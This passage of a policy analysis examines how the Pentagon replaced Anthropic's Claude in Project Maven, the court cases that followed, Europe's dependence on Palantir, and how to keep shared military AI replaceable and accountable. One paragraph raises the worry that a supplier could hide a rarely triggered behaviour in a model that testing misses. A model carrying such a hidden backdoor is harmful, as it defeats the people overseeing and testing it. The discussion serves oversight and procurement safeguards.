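Civilian agencies removed Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Treasury withdrew Anthropic's models within about a week. Removing Claude from the military was harder because staff used it inside other companies' products. Fortune (2026) cited a Defense One report that removal there could take months. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become.

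The department's chief information officer set a 180-day deadline, which ran out on 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the Maven part had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the president's order, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

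The quality of the replacements is less clear. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster than both. Michael led the failed negotiations, and the department has not published a comparison. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that the Pentagon was reportedly struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the reports they cite for the struggle date from March, so they don't contradict what Michael said six months later.

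By May the department had also signed agreements with eight leading AI developers that allowed all lawful uses, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. An executive at Oracle, which sells the department cloud computing, told reporters that officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four providers instead of one.

New models still took time to arrive, even on unclassified networks. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, alongside Grok, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

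### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. The law at issue concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, and Lin found that it did not cover Anthropic. Officials had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had deployed it, and that the model would not change by itself. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

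On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. He found that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the law and the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

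Lin's finding about access covers only models already in use. Anthropic can't change the copy of Claude that the department is running, but it trains the next one. The department tests each new model before approving it. Those tests should catch ordinary faults, but they might miss a behaviour that someone deliberately hid and that appears only in rare circumstances. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every company that trains a model for the military.

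On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In mid-November the case was still open and the September ruling was in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

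Winning in court would not bring Claude back into Maven. Lin's order left the department free to choose its AI supplier, and Maven's users had already moved to other models by the time either court ruled. A supplier may win compensation or clear its name through litigation, but the process is too slow to keep a military system running.

### What would a common model interface have changed?

A common model interface is an agreed format for sending a model text, files and a list of tools, and for receiving its reply. It lets software switch models without engineers rewriting the connection. Palantir already had something similar. It says its software can work with many models, and its commercial customers choose from a catalogue. But the classified version of Maven had no second approved model to switch to.

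Replacing a model also changes behavior that the interface doesn't control. Suppose a headquarters uses Claude to read 500 reports a night, with the instruction "flag anything urgent". Staff adjusted the wording until Claude flagged about 20. Another model, given the same instruction through the same interface, might flag 90, or 5. Staff would then have to rewrite the instruction and check the results against reports that officers have already sorted. They also learn where a model tends to go wrong, and the new one will make different mistakes.

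Approval takes longer still, because a rival's model needs the same checks as a new version of Claude. Before anyone could use a new version operationally, the department and its cloud providers tested its security and compared its answers to realistic prompts with those of earlier models and of people.

The table below uses invented figures, chosen so that the first column adds up to the six months that the president allowed.

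| Work needed | Custom connection | Common interface | Common interface and a second model already approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the new model | 4 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Obtain security approval | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 0 |
| Rewrite and test the instructions | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Retrain staff | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Total | 26 weeks | 22 weeks | 3 weeks |

If these figures are roughly right, the interface alone saves a month, and most of the saving comes from having a second model ready. Keeping a second model ready costs money every year, since staff must test both models whenever either supplier releases a new version. But the same 500 sorted reports can test any company's model equally well, so an army that owns a good set of tests has already done much of the work of switching.

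One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, and blamed GenAI.mil's lack of a programming interface and its inability to work inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, but the complaint was about missing connections to other software, which a better model would not have fixed.

Having several suppliers protects the department only if they are unlikely to leave for the same reason. All eight accepted the same contract term, so another demand of this kind could put pressure on several of them at once. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. They wrote in a personal capacity, but Google's employees have changed their employer's mind before.

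### Google's withdrawal in 2018

Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir quickly took its place, and Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision company Clarifai also joined. Google left by choice, but in 2026 the customer expelled a supplier that wanted to stay on its own terms and had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

The Pentagon replaced Google fairly easily, probably because the project was about a year old and few commanders depended on it. Claude had become part of wartime work by the time the dispute began, and removing it took seven months. Palantir would be harder to replace than either, because so much else now runs on its platform.

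Toh and Mullins write that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military. That is hard to reconcile with the Marine Corps's description of the platform as government-owned. If they are right, the department could keep its data after a break with Palantir but might lose the right to run the software. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain AI, starting with the data systems, and accept that this will be less efficient at first. The government would still buy commercial technology where it saves money.

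### Europe's dependence on an American platform

Allies that use Maven depend on both Palantir and the government it answers to. As written, Hegseth's order of 27 February would have barred US military contractors, including Palantir, from dealing with Anthropic at all, even for products they sell abroad. An allied army that used Claude through Palantir could have lost it over a dispute it had no part in. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban, but only six months later.

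NATO bought an existing American product because that was the fastest way to meet an urgent need. The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says* reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernising the alliance, told Politico in May 2026 that he saw "no real competitor" able to deliver something similar quickly enough. He told European companies that they were in a race and had to produce working systems within months or years. He thought Europe could realistically aim in the short term for control over its own data, intellectual property and decisions about sharing information, since full independence would take much longer.

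To reduce reliance on one supplier, Vandier pushed companies to make interoperable products so that NATO countries could switch or rotate suppliers if they were dissatisfied, according to The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*. The Pentagon's experience suggests that this is necessary but not enough. Switching requires a second product that already works, and Vandier himself says there isn't one. Interoperability would still help a future competitor, since NATO could connect its product to the same data.

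Germany has been more reluctant. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, head of the German armed forces' cyber branch, ruled out Palantir for the military's planned secure cloud. Digital Today, citing the news site Cryptopolitan, reports that he was concerned about the role of outside personnel, particularly people linked to Palantir, in operating Maven, rather than about the software's performance. He also could not imagine giving an American company access to Germany's national databases. The final contract was due before the end of 2026, after summer tests of products from two German companies and the French company ChapsVision.

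Even so, German forces already use analysis that NATO and some of its members produce with Maven. Refusing the software addresses Daum's main concern by keeping Palantir's staff away from German databases, but it does not protect Germany from errors in Maven's analysis or from losing that analysis if the platform stops.

### The state of the national alternatives

France has tried the longest to build its own alternative. Its procurement agency started Artemis in 2017, after seeing how well Palantir's Gotham software worked in Afghanistan. Two years later a joint venture between Atos and Thales took over the project, which by some estimates had cost more than €120 million by 2024. In May 2026 The Wald Brief, a newsletter, quoted an officer who supervised the project as saying that it now works, but described it as closer to a system for combining data than to an equivalent of Maven. A military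 engineer on the project said that Artemis could not yet designate targets, and hoped for something like a real alternative by 2027.

| System | Maker | State in May 2026, according to The Wald Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis | Thales, for the French military | Combines data but does not designate targets |
| Argonos | ChapsVision, France | Chosen in 2024 to replace Gotham at France's domestic intelligence service; the second part of the contract is pending |
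| SitaWare | Systematic, Denmark | In use, including by NATO; the French military bought it in 2025 after cancelling a French project |
| DELTA | Developed in Ukraine | In wartime use, sometimes together with Palantir's software |
| Octostar's platform | Octostar, Italy | In development, without a major contract |

SitaWare and DELTA show that Europeans can build command software that armies actually use, but none of the five is known to do everything that Maven does. The Wald Brief favours European independence, which makes its cautious verdict on Artemis more convincing.

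The French intelligence service's experience also shows that leaving a platform can take years, even after an organisation has decided to do so. The service had used Palantir's Gotham since 2016 and chose a replacement in 2024. In 2025 it renewed Palantir's contract for a three-year transition, so the company may still be working there in 2028. The Pentagon replaced a language model in seven months, during a war, because it kept the surrounding platform.

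### Is a national system worth the cost?

National systems can recreate the incompatibility that NATO bought Maven to avoid. If five countries each ran their own platform alongside NATO's, there would be 15 pairs of platforms to connect. A common format would require only six adapters, one per platform, but each country would still have its own definitions of a threat or a ready unit. Artemis does follow NATO's standards, so it should be able to exchange data with allied systems. France's choice of SitaWare shows that a country can reduce its dependence on Washington without building everything itself, although it then depends on a Danish company.

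A national system doesn't remove dependence on a single supplier. France needs Thales to finish Artemis, much as the Pentagon needs Palantir. But French courts and ministers have authority over Thales, so France can settle a dispute with the company under its own law.

A rough calculation shows when the extra cost of a national system is justified. Suppose Maven is worth 100 points to a country over ten years, half of them in a single crisis. A national system does everything 70 percent as well, so it is worth 70. Let q be the chance that Washington cuts off access during the crisis. Relying on Maven alone is worth 100 − 50q on average, which is less than 70 only if q is above 60 percent. Few European governments are likely to think a cut-off is that probable, so replacing Maven with a weaker national product looks like a poor choice.

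Keeping the national system as a backup looks better. If Washington cuts off Maven, the backup recovers 70 percent of the 50 points at stake, or 35. If q is the chance of a cutoff, the backup adds 35q points on average, which is 3.5 points when q is 10 percent and 10.5 when q is 30 percent. A country should pay for the backup if it costs less than that gain. Bruno de San Nicola, a French colonel working with NATO, reached a similar view in December 2025, describing Maven and Artemis as complementary.

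The result depends heavily on the 70 percent figure. A backup system that can't designate targets is worth much less to a headquarters that needs to strike, and one that staff have never used in an exercise may be worth almost nothing at the start of a crisis. A country that wants a usable backup has to do some of its everyday work on that system, with live data and trained people, and accept slightly worse results on those days.

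## What rules and tests keep a shared system replaceable and someone answerable for it?

A headquarters that splits its work among several suppliers can replace any one of them more easily, but it may find it harder to tell who caused a mistake. It needs to test whether a replacement works and record what each component did.

### One wrong strike recommendation

Suppose a coalition headquarters assembles its targeting software from several sources. An American company supplies the model that detects vehicles in drone video. An ally's mapping agency maintains the map layer that records what each building is used for. Another American company supplies the language model that writes summaries. The officer who approves strikes comes from a third country.

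At 14:10 the detection model marks two trucks in a courtyard as rocket launchers, with a score of 0.78. They are drilling rigs for water wells, whose folded masts look like launch tubes from above. The map's 2021 entry lists the building as a military depot, but a farming cooperative bought it in 2023. The language model receives the detection and the map entry and writes "Two rocket launchers confirmed at military depot", leaving out the score and the entry's date. The officer approves a strike at 14:13, and it kills six people at the cooperative.

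Everyone involved has a defence. The detection company had warned that about one in five detections at that score are wrong. The mapping agency had put a date beside its label. The language model's supplier had told customers to check summaries against the sources. The officer saw the word "confirmed" on an approved system.

Investigators could settle much of this by replaying the case and correcting one thing at a time. If the map had shown a cooperative, the officer would probably have asked for another look. A summary that read "possible launchers, depot label from 2021" might have had the same effect. Several different corrections could have prevented the strike, so there may be no single culprit.

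| Step | Error | Record that investigators need | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Drilling rigs labelled as launchers | Video frame, model version, score, alert threshold | The supplier, and the office that set the threshold |
| Map | Label out of date since 2023 | The label's author and date, and any later checks | The mapping agency, and the command that accepted old labels |
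| Summary | A probable detection became "confirmed" | The text and instructions the model received, its version, its output | The team that tested the summaries, and the supplier |
| Approval | Three minutes, with no check of the sources | The screen as it appeared, and what the officer opened | The officer, and the commander who set the procedure |

The records are useful only if investigators can link them, so each component has to pass the same case number to the next. A common interface is a natural place to include that number. Investigators also need the original summary, since a language model can write different text from the same input.

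Storing a record of every decision is cheap. At 20 megabytes per record, 1,000 decisions an hour would fill about 175 terabytes a year. Protecting the records is harder, because an enemy who stole them would learn how the force picks its targets. Some systems have lacked much simpler records; the Army's memo on its command prototype reported no log of users' actions.

### Who could be held to account?

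Military law generally judges officers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the officer in the example had no way to see the map entry's date, the case against them is weak. The case is stronger if one click would have shown the date. Commanders also share the blame if they set a pace that left no time to check. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, warns that people tend to defer to a machine's output, especially under pressure. A human approval therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked the output independently.

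Under international law, a country is responsible for what its armed forces do, whoever made the software. The companies that supply it are harder to hold liable. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Boyle v. United Technologies protects contractors from many lawsuits over equipment that met government-approved specifications, provided they disclosed the dangers they knew about. It is less clear how far the decision protects the seller of a commercial AI model, because the government didn't write its specification. A government customer can end the contract, but to recover money it generally has to show that the supplier broke a written promise, such as a maximum rate of false detections on an agreed test.

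Toh and Ayoub found that US policy on autonomous weapons leaves open who is accountable when such a weapon causes unlawful harm. The department's framework for investigating civilian harm also doesn't address AI's role in a decision. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 makes commanders accountable for obligations on civil liberties and privacy, but that would not settle the case of the drilling rigs. Armed forces could close some of the gap by naming an official for each module, before it enters use, who signs for its test results and known limits.

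### When does a changed module need a new review?

After the strike, the headquarters will want a better detection model, and its lawyers will have to decide whether the replacement needs approval. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Most NATO members have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

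The main American rules on autonomy are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds need a legal review when the department buys or modifies them. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include systems that defend bases or vehicles under an operator's supervision and engage equipment, such as incoming missiles, but not people.

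Suppose a supplier retrains an autonomous weapon that attacks tanks to attack trucks as well. If the change is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval, the weapon needs both senior reviews again. If the Air Force changes the mission software on an uncrewed jet that attacks only targets a pilot has picked, the jet needs a legal review and suitable tests, but not the senior reviews. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably does not cover the coalition's detection model, which only advises an officer.

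CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the model in the example under review, along with many routine updates, so reviewers would need a quick way to approve harmless ones.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" difference. If a supplier retrains a model every month and each version differs a little from the last, the twelfth may behave very differently from the one officials approved, even though no single change looked substantial. Testers can catch this by comparing every version with the approved one instead of with its predecessor.

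It is unclear how often the senior reviews happen. According to Toh and Ayoub, the department disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had needed one, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need, though Congress began requiring reports on these waivers in 2025.

NSPM-11 required the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't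 Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. There is also a reasonable case for an update, because the 2023 text predates the language models now used in targeting software.

Allies add their own rules. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* lists incompatible legal and regulatory structures among the obstacles for American-led coalitions that use AI. For example, one country might let officers act on a single source while another requires two. Only some officers in the headquarters could then act on a recommendation based on one video feed, so the shared software needs to track which rule applies to each officer.

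Separate national reviews can also take longer than a software version stays current. Even if a supplier releases a version every four weeks and each of nine countries reviews it in three, all nine can use the current version for only one week in four. They could shorten the reviews by sharing one set of test results, from which each country's lawyers would draw their own conclusions.

### Safeguards for the interface and the contract

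Conformance tests, which check that a product follows an interface, reduce the risk that a replacement will not fit. They need to include the other products a module will work with. In an exercise off California, the Navy struggled to coordinate BlackSea Technologies drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software and called a safety stand-down. Toh and Ayoub attribute the problem to a mismatch between the two contractors' software, which Anduril said it later fixed. A joint test in a harbour might have found the mismatch, which a check of message formats could easily have missed.

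Good tests need staff who don't work for the supplier. Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, which oversees 268 weapon systems, and ended its contractor support. The department also relied on Scale AI, one of its language model suppliers, to develop a framework for testing such models. That reduces the demand on scarce experts, but a company with products to sell shouldn't decide alone what counts as passing.

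Rights to data and interfaces protect a buyer whose supplier refuses to cooperate. The U.S. Code requires the military departments to obtain interface documents and to provide engineers and money to maintain the interfaces. For AI, *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) recommends going further, with model contract clauses that give the government unlimited rights in the training data it provides and in models trained on that data, including their source code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

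The clause suits a small vision model that a contractor trains on military video. A company that spent billions on a general model is unlikely to hand over its weights just because an army adjusted the model with some of its own reports. For such products, it is more realistic for the department to negotiate enough access to audit the system and monitor its risks, as Toh and Ayoub propose. Waiting can be expensive, and they cite the F-35 fighter, where leaving maintenance to Lockheed Martin made repairs harder to oversee and costs harder to control.

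Control over changes to a standard matters as much as access to it, because a supplier that can rewrite an interface can shut out its rivals. The Air Force keeps the final say on the interface for its uncrewed jets, and a public process would also let competitors and allies see proposed changes and object. That process would cause delays, and a commander who needs a new message for a new kind of jamming can't wait for a comment period. The owner of the standard could therefore allow emergency changes that lapse after 90 days unless the process confirms them. There is little direct evidence on how well such rules work for military AI.

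Two working implementations show that a specification is complete enough for an outsider to build from. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, raises a specification to its highest level only after at least two independent implementations have worked together in wide use. Hegseth's acquisition reforms of November 2025 told contractors to maintain "at least two qualified sources" for critical content, according to Bright and colleagues. That is a weaker requirement than a second working product, because a qualified source is a company that could supply the product. The main cost is paying for the second product, and the two may still share mistakes, because programmers working from the same specification often make the same ones.

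The ability to export data protects the work that users have done inside a platform. Bright and colleagues want contracts to specify the export formats and require the supplier to help with the switch to a new system. Switching costs are large even for office software. The US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google's product would have cost, to avoid the even higher cost of switching.

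An export file is weak evidence that a platform can be replaced until someone loads it into another product. If a command had 2,000 workflows on its platform, engineers could move a random 50 to a rival's product and compare the results. If all 50 worked, the command could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 6 percent of the 2,000, or about 120 workflows, would fail.

### Safeguards for daily operation

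On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes and later promised to release such updates in stages. If it had started with 1 percent of the computers and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed about 85,000.

Releasing updates in stages works best for catching faults that appear quickly. If a flaw appears on average once in 1,000 days of use by a single unit, a three-day trial with ten units has only a 3 percent chance of revealing it. Staging also delays urgent security fixes for most units, so commanders need the power to skip stages when an attack is under way.

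A unit can keep working when it loses its connection to the hub, as Ukraine's drone crews lost theirs during the Starlink outage, if it has the software and recent data it needs on its own computers. The equipment costs money, an enemy may capture it, and the data goes out of date, so every symbol on the local map should show how old its data is. Local computers also have to keep their own activity records and pass them on after the connection returns, or investigators will have no evidence from the hours when mistakes are most likely. Units can test this arrangement by disconnecting the hub during ordinary exercises.

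### A replacement drill

Bright and colleagues, staff of a contractor and a Navy engineering centre, recommend quarterly exercises in moving work between suppliers. There is little public evidence on such exercises. Their article reports that software from several suppliers was available more than 99.5 percent of the time in a Pentagon experiment, but it gives no underlying data.

The headquarters in the strike example could test its detection model in the following way. All the numbers are invented.

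1. The commander sets a minimum standard in advance. The software must find at least 80 percent of the vehicles in a test set.
2. On a morning that the staff don't know beforehand, an umpire disconnects the model from an exercise copy of the system. Real operations continue on the old model.
3. The staff connect a second supplier's model that already has security approval. The original supplier's engineers may not help, since in a real dispute they might refuse.
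4. Both models process the same 1,000 images, of which 400 contain a vehicle.
5. The staff adjust the settings, retrain, and repeat the test until the replacement meets the standard.
6. The umpire plants an outdated map label, and an investigator has one day to trace it from the records.

Suppose the replacement produces its first results after 6 hours and meets the standard after 78.

| Measure | Old model | Replacement, day 1 | Replacement, day 10 |
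|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found, out of 400 | 340 | 300 | 332 |
| False alarms on 600 empty images | 30 | 72 | 36 |
| Total alerts | 370 | 372 | 368 |
| Functions working, out of 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Retraining per officer | None | 2 hours | 6 hours |

On the first day officers would see almost the same number of alerts as before and might conclude that nothing had changed, although missed vehicles had risen from 60 to 100. By the tenth day the two models would perform similarly. If the old model found 28 vehicles that the replacement missed, and the replacement found 20 that the old one missed, the difference of 8 could be due to chance.

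The test set also makes the replacement look better than it would in use, because real drone video is mostly empty. If 100 images in every 10,000 contain a vehicle, the old model produces about 580 alerts, of which 85 are right. On its first day, the replacement produces about 1,263, of which 75 are right. At two minutes per alert, checking them takes 42 hours instead of 19. The headquarters should also test with a realistic mix of images, or it will underestimate how many people it needs to check alerts.

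With 20 officers retraining for six hours each and ten engineers working 40 hours each, the drill takes 520 hours of work. Four drills a year would occupy about one person full time. That is little compared with the months of work the Pentagon has put into replacing Claude. In 2025, a drill on the classified version of Maven would have failed at the third step because no second model had approval.

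A drill on one model doesn't show whether the headquarters could leave the whole platform, which would disrupt far more work. But the headquarters could move one complete task, such as tracking bridges, to another company's platform for a week to see what breaks.

### What binds now and what is only proposed

NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also gave them 120 days to update their buying procedures so they can quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers, and to submit standard methods for testing AI, including conformity checks.

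The memorandum directs officials and gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it. Companies become bound by its terms when they sign contracts that contain them, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects such contracts to follow (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The memorandum also makes sudden replacements more likely by telling agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year.

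| Safeguard | Binding on US programs | Optional or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests | Officials must verify major interfaces, as far as practicable | A common test for AI modules, which NSPM-11 ordered |
| Rights to data and interfaces | Interface documents, by law | Training data, weights and audit access, by contract |
| Control of changes | The Air Force's ownership of its own standards; NSPM-11's bar on unapproved changes, once in contracts | Public comment on changes |
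| Two implementations | Two qualified sources, as department policy | A second product that runs |
| Export | Whatever each contract includes | Standard formats and paid help with moving |
| Staged updates | Tests after changes to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The stages themselves |
| Activity records | Auditable technology in those weapons | One record linking model, map, summary and approval |
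| Local operation | Whatever each program requires | A general duty |
| Replacement drills | None | Quarterly exercises |

Congress may add duties on the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports progress in committee, but neither measure binds anyone unless it becomes law. Human authority would help settle who answers for the drilling rigs only if the law also required records of what the human saw.

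### The dispute over remedies

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own AI capacity. They argue that the military mostly rents its AI and so has little control over the models and data that guide its decisions. They cite the government's growing outsourcing of technology from the 1980s. The government expected competition to lower costs, but after the Cold War the industry merged into a few dominant firms and costs did not fall.

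That record shows that outsourcing can destroy the competition it depends on. It doesn't show that the government could build good AI infrastructure itself, and France's long wait for Artemis is a reason to doubt that it could. DefenseScoop's opinion article *What happens inside the Pentagon is special* (2026) argues that custom-built systems create problems of their own, including the need for full-time staff to keep them running, and that the government gets better results when it buys what industry has already made.

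Commercial buying keeps prices down only when buyers can compare products. Toh and Ayoub note that the department has bought Maven licences as a commercial item, which spares the supplier from certifying its costs, although few civilian customers need software that handles secret data. They report that Honeywell doubled the price of an engine for the Chinook helicopter after officials classed it as commercial. The remedy in NSPM-11 is to bring in more suppliers. That can work for language models, where several companies offer similar products, but it works much less well for a platform with no close rival.

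*The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, 2026) calls for common terms for military AI across services, agencies and countries. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* recommends a similar vocabulary for American forces, allies and industry. Common terms matter because the line between "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" decides which weapons get a senior review, and Just Security reports that people routinely confuse such terms. They also take few resources to adopt. But they would not give a headquarters a second model or the right to inspect the first, or settle what counts as a threat on a supplier's map.

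These remedies are compatible, and the department has started to combine two of them. Modern War Institute's *Shattering the Software Stovepipes* describes Open DAGIR, a Pentagon agreement that brings outside companies' tools into a data environment the government owns. This split makes sense because the government most needs to own what it would need as soon as a supplier left, which is the data, the definitions that can trigger a strike, the test sets and the activity records. It can buy most of the rest, as long as at least two products work with what it owns.

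Both sides of the ownership dispute assume that the department can tell good software from bad, but it has not always been able to. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for AI-assisted headsets and had spent about $1.5 billion by 2023. Toh and Ayoub report that officials had not set basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing the headsets, and that most of the soldiers who tried them reported at least one physical impairment. A government team, or a buyer with several competing bids, could also have failed to set those measures.
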